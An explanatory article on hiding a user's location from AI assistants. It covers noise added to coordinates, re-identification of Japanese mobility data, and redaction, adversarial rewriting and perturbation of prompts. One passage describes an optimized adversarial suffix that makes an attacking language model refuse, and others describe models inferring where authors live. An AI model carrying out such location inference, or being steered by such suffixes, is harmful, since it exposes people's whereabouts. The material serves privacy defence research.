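| 365 | 0.9 km |

A month of daily weather questions would thus let an observer who started with the wrong town find roughly the right district. Finding the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports is more accurate and should reduce the error for 30 reports to about 2.6 km. Snapping makes the averages less exact, but how often each city comes up still gives information about where the home is.

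The formal guarantee also weakens as reports accumulate. Andrés and colleagues show that $n$ independent reports together satisfy the condition only with $n\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For two houses 1 km apart, the limit rises from a factor of 1.15 after one report to 64 after 30 reports.

A product should therefore draw one noisy point for each home, store it and report it every time. Thirty copies of that point reveal no more about the home than one copy. But an unlucky draw is permanent, so about one user in 20 would keep getting forecasts for a place more than 34 km away.

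### When the user moves

A stored noisy point is only useful near the place it was generated for. If the woman in Graz spends a weekend in Vienna and the app keeps reporting the same point, she gets the weather around Graz. The app could generate a new point in each place, but the total privacy loss would then grow with the number of places.

If an app sends ten reports during a journey, each with fresh noise, the limit for a parallel route 1 km away is a factor of 4, compared with 1.15 for a single report. For a parallel route 10 km away, it is about a million. A person can also travel only so far between reports, so each report helps an observer interpret the others.

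Storing one draw for home and another for work avoids the averaging problem, but it gives the user two stable labels. Anyone who learns whose labels they are can recognize that person later. The app also uses the true location to decide when the user has left a place. If it draws again after every move of more than 1 km, a changed report shows that the user has moved at least that far. The guarantee for a single draw doesn't cover this information.

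Andrés and colleagues expected that adding noise to a whole series of locations at once would work better than treating each point separately, but left this for later research. More than a decade later, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi tested the method on real movements and reported in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2026) that the problem is still open.

### 100,000 trajectories from Japan

Mishra and colleagues used YJMob100K, a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers had replaced the coordinates with cells in an unlabelled grid and the dates with day numbers. The researchers reversed both changes.

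To find the place, Mishra and colleagues compared the density of people on the grid with public population data for Japan's ten largest cities, trying eight rotations and mirror images. Nagoya matched best. An earlier paper, *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, had already pointed to Nagoya, but without recovering exact coordinates or dates. Mishra and colleagues then shifted the grid to find the closest match. They describe the result as precise to the metre, which seems too strong, because the step size they give is 0.01 degrees, or about a kilometre.

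To find the dates, they looked for days without the usual commuter peaks. Besides weekends, there were five such days, one of them a Tuesday. Only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar between 2015 and 2024 matched this pattern. It started on 15 September 2019, and the Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement. With these dates, the quietest day in residential areas was 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

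The researchers measured how many people an observer could single out. They deliberately didn't try to name anyone, although the paper's subtitle refers to "re-identifying" 100,000 trajectories. Knowing one point, meaning a cell and a time, was enough to single out 13% of users, and knowing two was enough for about 97%. The combination of home and workplace cells was unique for about 68% of users, and adding a third frequently visited place raised this to 91%.

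The researchers then tested whether geo-indistinguishability would have helped. They added planar Laplace noise to every point, at a setting they describe as corresponding to a radius of 1 km, and Nagoya was still the best match. This is unsurprising, because a factor of 4 at 1 km would move each point by an average of 1.4 km. That is too little to hide a city of more than two million people, and the guarantee doesn't cover hiding one.

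The result for homes is more relevant to an individual user. Noise increased the error in guessing where people lived, but the researchers call the increase limited. They drew fresh noise for every point, so someone who spent 75 nights at home supplied many reports of that location, each with independent noise. The test therefore shows the danger of drawing new noise each time, but it is weak evidence about a product that reuses a single draw. The researchers don't report how many trajectories remained unique after the noise.

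They ran a similar test with a form of ordinary differential privacy, in which software reports the true cell with a certain probability and otherwise picks any other cell at random. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 or less made people's homes and workplaces much harder to find but badly distorted the data on where the population was. An $\varepsilon$ of 6 or more gave a good picture of the population but exposed homes again. On a grid of 40,000 cells, $\varepsilon = 6$ means reporting the true cell only 1% of the time. That is probably enough to reveal a home, because the false reports scatter over the whole grid while the home cell recurs.

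### Fitting the noise to the map

Planar Laplace noise does not account for features such as streets and rivers. Moving a reported location 500 m along a street may hardly change the driving distance to a destination, while moving it 500 m across a river may add several kilometres. A computer can instead choose the probability of reporting each place from each true location, to minimise the expected loss under the privacy condition. With 5,000 places, this requires 25 million probabilities, which is too many for the usual methods.

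*PANDA* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) reduces the size of the problem. Each user's device picks a random set of places, favouring those near the user, and sends the set to a server. The server calculates the best probabilities only for those places. The device downloads the result and uses the probabilities for the place nearest to its true location to pick a location to report at random.

In a test on the road map of Rome with 5,000 possible places and $\varepsilon$ at 5 per km, loss was defined as the error in estimated travel distance to randomly placed destinations. The average loss was 275 m, compared with 1,387 m for the exponential mechanism, which draws from a list of places with probabilities that fall with distance from the true location. This error matters more for a taxi service than for a weather query.

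Planar Laplace wasn't part of that comparison. *DISTA-LP*, a follow-up from the same group (Oluwole, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did include it and measured loss as the plain distance between the true and reported places. PANDA's loss was only about 5 to 17% lower than planar Laplace's. Even this figure may be unreliable, because the reported loss for planar Laplace was nearly identical at $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, although the average displacement should have fallen by 60%.

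PANDA also has drawbacks that planar Laplace doesn't. Its guarantee may fail with a small probability, which Liu and Qiu set at one in ten million. The set of places a device sends reveals something about its location, so it uses up part of the privacy allowance. The calculation for Rome took about 26 seconds with 50 users, whereas a phone can draw planar Laplace noise almost instantly without a server.

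### Weather and pharmacies

Whether a noisy location is useful to an assistant depends on the question. Andrés and colleagues list weather forecasts among the services that don't rely heavily on a precise location. If the noise moves the point by 14.4 km on average, a forecast for flat country would usually still be right, but in the Alps the noisy point could be a thousand metres higher than the user. For a phone on a mobile network, the noisy point would normally be far more accurate than an IP address lookup, which typically gives the wrong city.

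This noise makes answers to a question like "Where's the nearest pharmacy?" unreliable. At the 10 km setting, the model may suggest a pharmacy in another town. At the 200 m setting, the pharmacy will be in the right part of town but may not be the nearest one.

A partial remedy is to search a larger area around the noisy point and, as DuckDuckGo does, discard results that are too far away. Andrés and colleagues give the example of a user in Paris looking for restaurants within 300 m. At the 200 m setting, a search within 990 m of the noisy point covers that whole area 95% of the time. It returns about 420 restaurants instead of 39, and they estimated the extra data at 318 kilobytes (51 kilobytes in Buenos Aires, where restaurants are sparser). The app must not widen the search when the noisy point is far from the user, because the size of the search would then reveal the error. At the 10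 km setting, the radius would have to be about 34 km, enough to include every pharmacy in Graz and the surrounding towns.

This remedy fits a map app better than a chat assistant whose model runs on the provider's servers. If the phone picks the restaurants within 300 m and sends that list back for the model to write about, the list reveals the location the noise was hiding.

### What the guarantee leaves out

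Who can see the exact location depends on where the software adds the noise. In the design by Andrés and colleagues, the phone adds it, so the provider never receives the true coordinates. A provider could instead add noise on its own servers, but this would protect the user only from the model, search partners and people who read the output.

When the phone adds noise to the coordinates, the provider still receives the user's internet address. On a fixed line, that address often locates the user about as well as the noisy point does, or better. The 10 km setting therefore does little to hide the user's location from the provider unless something else, such as a VPN, hides the address.

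Noise is more promising against location leakage. If the model sets a published story in Leibnitz, a reader can't rule out that the writer lives in Graz, provided the app reuses one noisy location instead of drawing a new one for each story. The operator could also tell the model that the location is deliberately inexact, so it doesn't present the town as a fact. This wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds even if everyone knows the method and the value of $\varepsilon$.

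No chat assistant described in the research literature seems to use geo-indistinguishability, though a company could use it without publishing a paper. The closest product is DuckDuckGo's search engine, which adds noise to the locations it sends to partners, but adding noise doesn't by itself guarantee geo-indistinguishability. Raes, Ruas and colleagues (2025) write in *INTACT* that they know of no location-protection method from the research literature in use on phones, and they blame this partly on the memory some methods need. Planar Laplace noise for a single point needs almost no memory, so memory can't explain its apparent absence from assistants.

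A more likely obstacle is that the guarantee covers only the coordinate. If the woman in Graz writes that she is waiting at Jakominiplatz, a square in the city centre, the model can place her to within about a hundred metres, however much noise the phone added. Her photograph of the clock tower would also reveal the city. Hiding those clues requires changing the message itself, and noise can be added there too. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, applies differential privacy to the characters of a prompt.

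## Removing location clues from the prompt itself

Deleting the place names from a message may not hide the location, because a text can reveal a place without naming it. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Reddit comment whose writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and walked by to see it live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

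Some texts contain almost nothing except the location clue. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the sentence "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", which suggests Japan. Microsoft's Azure tool masked nothing in it. After language models rewrote the sentence several times, Japan could still be inferred, and one version had replaced the vending machines with jars.

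Researchers have tried masking named items (redaction), having a language model reword the text (rewriting), and randomly changing words or characters (perturbation). The table applies each method to an invented message in which the woman in Graz asks the assistant to write an apology to her boss.

| Method | Message |
|---|---|
| None | The 4 tram broke down at Jakominiplatz, so I walked past the clock tower and got to work late. |
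| Redaction | The 4 tram broke down at ADDRESS, so I walked past the clock tower and got to work late. |
| Rewriting | My tram broke down on the way, so I walked and got to work late. |
| Perturbation of words | The 6 train fell down near Marienplatz, so I strolled past the watch spire and came to job early. |
| Perturbation of characters | Thq 4 t;am brokV doRn at J#kom7nip%atQ, s9 I waZke4 pa=t tje clXck Mow3r anD g:t to w+rk laUe! |

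### Masking named items

Privacy Filter, a recent redaction tool from OpenAI, is an open model small enough to run on the user's own computer. It masks eight categories of item, and the only one for places is private addresses. On a standard benchmark it found 98% of the labelled items, but that score doesn't measure what a reader could infer from the remaining text.

Privacy Filter has no category for a tram line or a clock tower. It might even leave Jakominiplatz in the message, because OpenAI wanted it to preserve public information that doesn't relate to a private individual. OpenAI says that the model "is not an anonymization tool".

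The best evidence on how well redaction hides location comes from Staab and colleagues. In their 2023 study of Reddit profiles, GPT-4 located about 86% of the labelled users from the original text and about 55% after masking. They later took 426 of the shorter profiles from that study and scored cities, states and countries separately. After Azure had masked the comments, GPT-4 still got 24.6% of the city labels right, 14.3% of the state labels and 59.2% of the country labels.

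Masking also damages the text. In a test with 50 people, Azure's masked versions of synthetic comments scored 0.47 for preserved meaning and 0.38 for readability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants considered only 37% of them usable in an online conversation.

Other redaction tools have the same weakness. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on synthetic texts about people with realistic American demographics. An attacking model could identify the person in 44% of the texts that stated personal facts in a standard form, and in 69% of those that used unusual forms. When the texts only implied the facts, most tools failed to reduce the risk. These figures are for identifying a person, not for location alone.

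### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Staab and colleagues had one language model attack the text and another repair it:

1. The attacker reads the text, guesses the author's personal attributes and explains its reasons.
2. The rewriter receives the guesses and reasons, and removes or generalises the words behind them.
3. The attacker tries again on the new text, without seeing the old one. The process ends when it can no longer infer the attributes or after a fixed number of rounds.

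In the message from Graz, the attacker would probably notice Jakominiplatz first, and the rewriter might replace it with "a square". In the next round, the attacker might notice that a line 4 and a clock tower also fit Graz, so the rewriter would remove those too, whereas redaction doesn't recheck the edited text.

With GPT-4 in both roles, and again as the final attacker, the results for location were:

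| | City | State | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure redaction | 24.6% | 14.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4, one round | 6.8% | 9.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4, two rounds | 4.1% | 0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4, three rounds | 1.3% | 0% | 46.1% |

Rewriting hid cities and states well but left almost half of the countries identifiable. Often only one or two specific references identify a city, while spelling, vocabulary and everyday habits throughout a text can suggest a country. The paper also reports that GPT-4 could still infer around 45% of all location labels after three rounds of rewriting. This figure is hard to reconcile with the table unless nearly all the labels were countries or the overall score gave credit for broader answers.

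GPT-4 protected the text better after two rounds with the attacker's feedback than after five rounds without it. Human ratings for preserved meaning fell with more rounds, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three, but stayed well above Azure's 0.47. The 100 rewritten texts averaged 0.89 for readability, and participants considered 93% of them usable.

Using GPT-4 to grade its own rewriting could have inflated the results, so Staab and colleagues checked them with other strong models as final attackers. The results agreed closely for the first four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about four percentage points.

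### A newer rewriter and a suffix that provokes refusals

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewriter more detailed guidance. Its method, TRACE, lists the words that contribute most to an inference, using a small model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly that model draws on each word. The attacker also writes out its reasoning step by step, quoting the evidence for each step. The rewriter then tries to change the text so that this reasoning no longer works.

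On synthetic comments, Llama 2 13B located 73.6% of the commenters before the defence and 6.9% afterwards. These percentages are consistent with 53 and 5 correct answers out of 72, so the sample was probably small. The attacker was also a small model from 2023. For stronger attackers, the paper gives only accuracy across all attributes, with no separate results for location. On a small set of real Reddit comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 32.9% with TRACE and to 42.9% with the older method of Staab and colleagues. A model acting as judge scored TRACE's texts at about 87 out of 100 for preserved meaning, readability and lack of invented details, and the older method's at 88.

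Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text unchanged and adding a suffix, a string of characters that makes an attacking model refuse. Software starts with a handwritten phrase and randomly replaces parts of it. It keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", and then to continue with a word such as "cannot". With this suffix, Llama 2 located none of the people who wrote the texts.

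The suffix is easier to defeat than a rewrite because it leaves the clues in the text. Without any defence, Llama 2 7B got 53.7% of all attributes right, and the suffix reduced this to 1.7%. When the attacker deleted up to 64 characters from the end, accuracy rose to 27.4%. When GPT-4o cleaned up the text first, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from zero to 33.9%.

Creating a suffix also requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and the researchers didn't apply the method to GPT or Gemini. The method suits public posts better than prompts, since someone asking a model to write an apology to her boss doesn't want to make it refuse.

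### Rewriting by hand

People can also reword their own messages, but they aren't very good at it. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, told them which attribute a model could infer, and asked them to prevent the inference without changing the meaning. The participants succeeded 27.6% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information from prompts, succeeded with 24% when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it substituted more general terms, counting only comments in which it found something to change. These rates cover eight attributes, including location.

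One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the building's name with "a famous palace", which wasn't enough to hide the city. A participant managed to hide it with a version that mentioned a "local ghost story spot", described the monarch only as a man and left out the ornate halls.

Most participants paraphrased, which often changed the wording but kept the clue. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting details and 67% for making them more general. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies.

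### Scrambling words and characters

Perturbation applies differential privacy to text. Word-level methods usually represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar ways are close together. They add noise to the numbers and replace the original word with one near the result. Opposites such as "late" and "early" often have similar embeddings, so an apology for arriving late could turn into one for arriving early.

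*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) explains why changing words separately protects a whole text poorly. A language model can infer the original meaning from the context of the remaining words, and the new text has exactly as many words as the old one. The privacy losses also add up, so with $\varepsilon = 3$ per word, the total for the 19-word message from Graz is 57. The researchers tested four methods on reviews, blog posts and emails, and had attackers try to identify the author, not the author's location.

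*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* describes a method that treats every character separately. With 94 printable characters to choose from, software keeps a character with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{93 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise replaces it with a random one. The remote model repairs the text as well as it can and then performs the task. The idea is that context allows the model to repair ordinary words but not rare ones, such as an unusual surname.

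The researchers tried this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B served as both assistant and attacker. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results for the medical records.

| $\varepsilon$ per character | Characters kept | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
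| 6.0 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 89.2% | 64.0% |

The researchers recommend a setting of 5.5 for this model. At that setting, a summary of the repaired text was about 80% similar to a summary of the original. A second attempt at repair raised the share of restored sensitive words to only 19.3%.

The test required exact spellings, so restoring "Stafford" as "Stratford" counted as a failure. Nobody asked the attacker where the patient lived, so these results don't measure how accurately it could infer location. An attacker could also infer a town from ordinary words that the model is supposed to restore, such as "tram" and "clock tower".

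The method also suits place names less well than surnames. The models restored cities and states more often than street names, because there are fewer cities and states and their names are more common. The paper argues that recovering a widely known name such as Barack Obama poses little risk, but Graz is also widely known, and recovering it reveals where the woman lives.

Suppose an observer knows that a scrambled word is either "Graz" or "Linz". Both names have four letters, and the method doesn't change a word's length. They differ in three letters, and at $\varepsilon = 5.5$ at least one of these survives 98% of the time, which is almost always enough to tell the towns apart. The researchers acknowledge that a list of candidates makes guessing easier, but they treat this as a different kind of attack that needs outside data, though any atlas contains such a list for towns.

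### Does differential privacy fit prompts?

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mismatch between differential privacy and language isn't limited to any one method. Differential privacy requires someone to decide which inputs count as neighbours, meaning inputs that should be hard to tell apart. Databases can be compared person by person and coordinates by distance, but language has no equivalent unit.

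If any two conversations count as neighbours, the apology has to look much like a request for a cake recipe, so the assistant can't help with either. If the unit is a word, the method can hide "Jakominiplatz" while the rest of the message still suggests Graz. Measuring similarity with embeddings doesn't solve this, because two prompts can have similar embeddings even when only one contains an identifying detail.

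Replacing a word with one of its neighbours also preserves any detail that all the neighbours share. In the paper's example, noise replaces a medication with a similar drug, which hides the exact prescription but still suggests the illness. Similarly, replacing Graz with Linz would still reveal the country, Austria.

Defenders can reply that differential privacy isn't meant to hide what neighbours have in common. Adding noise to coordinates also leaves the region visible, and designers accept this because they chose to protect the town. They can likewise choose what to protect in text and publish that choice. The guarantee then holds against every attacker, including models that don't exist yet, while tests of redaction and rewriting cover only the attackers tested. Perturbation also doesn't depend on recognising sensitive items. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*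 gives the example of "j.holmes ext 74219", which a redaction tool might miss because of its format.

Meisenbacher and colleagues found that having a language model reconstruct text garbled by perturbation always made it more coherent. Reconstruction sometimes also made the author harder to identify, but in other cases it helped the attacker. They recommend it as a final step before sharing the text.

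The reply shows that a guarantee for text is possible, but not that the available guarantees protect a location. At $\varepsilon = 5.5$ per character, an output can be up to 15 million times as likely if the original word was "Graz" as if it was "Linz", whereas the coordinate setting in the previous section allowed a factor of 4 at 10 km. Any protection the character method gives therefore comes mostly from the fact that current models struggle to repair rare words. That is a test result, and it could change with better models.

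Product makers seem unconvinced so far. Ganesh and colleagues found 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts, and none used differential privacy.

### Where the software runs

Like the programs that edit photographs, a rewriter has to process the original text. In the main experiments by Staab and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, the rewriter ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI received every clue it later removed.

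Running the rewriter locally solves this. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, came close to GPT-4, and that even smaller open models outperformed Azure. The 70B model needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, but they expect smaller models to become good enough for phones. They estimated that five rounds with the 8B version on a hosting service would cost $0.002 per comment. Users might mind waiting for several rounds before every message more than they mind the price.

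Redaction and character noise need much less computing power, and either could run in a browser extension. *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes disguising the embeddings and sending them to the provider instead of words. This requires a provider that accepts embeddings and a trusted third party with access to the internal calculations of the provider's model, so it would not work through an ordinary chat window.

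None of these methods changes the location metadata, so the provider's software may still put "Graz" in the system prompt above the rewritten message.

### When the question needs the place

The apology doesn't depend on the town, so the rewritten message works as well as the original. But if the woman asks whether it will stay dry until noon, the question can't be answered without the town. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes removing only the personal details that the request doesn't need. For the forecast, software could keep "Graz" and delete the square, the tram line and her workplace. For a question about the nearest pharmacy, it would have to keep the square, so rewriting would do little for her privacy.

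Some tools, such as *CAMP* (2026), replace real details with invented ones and put the originals back into the reply. This suits a letter, because the model can use a false address and the software can correct it afterwards. But if a tool replaced Graz with Linz in a weather question, the user would get the forecast for Linz with the name Graz on it.

### Long conversations and stronger attackers

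Software that checked the four posts from Nottingham one at a time might not have flagged the first three. *CAMP* therefore tracks what the user has revealed over the whole conversation. In four synthetic conversations, it sent no real personal items to the outside model, while a tool that masked each message separately let through three to six types of item per conversation. The test counted the items sent but didn't check whether an attacker could infer anything from the remaining text.

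Earlier messages normally stay in the context, so the location clues in them remain after the user changes the subject. *PrivDrift* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether later questions can still draw such details out of a model. A rewriter installed halfway through a conversation can't remove clues from messages the user has already sent.

A rewriter also has to know what to look for. Krčo and colleagues found that Staab and colleagues' method reduced the risk drastically when it had the exact list of attributes to hide, but worked less well with a generic or inaccurate list. A short list is enough for a user who cares only about location, but it's hard to list everything that matters for someone who wants to avoid identification in general.

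Attackers may also have better tools than those used in these tests. Staab and colleagues warn that text that defeats GPT-4 may not defeat a more capable model or one with background knowledge. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of rewriting used only attackers that couldn't search the web. A web search could trace a remark about a tram breakdown to a town, even if the rewriter's simulated attacker found no clue in it.
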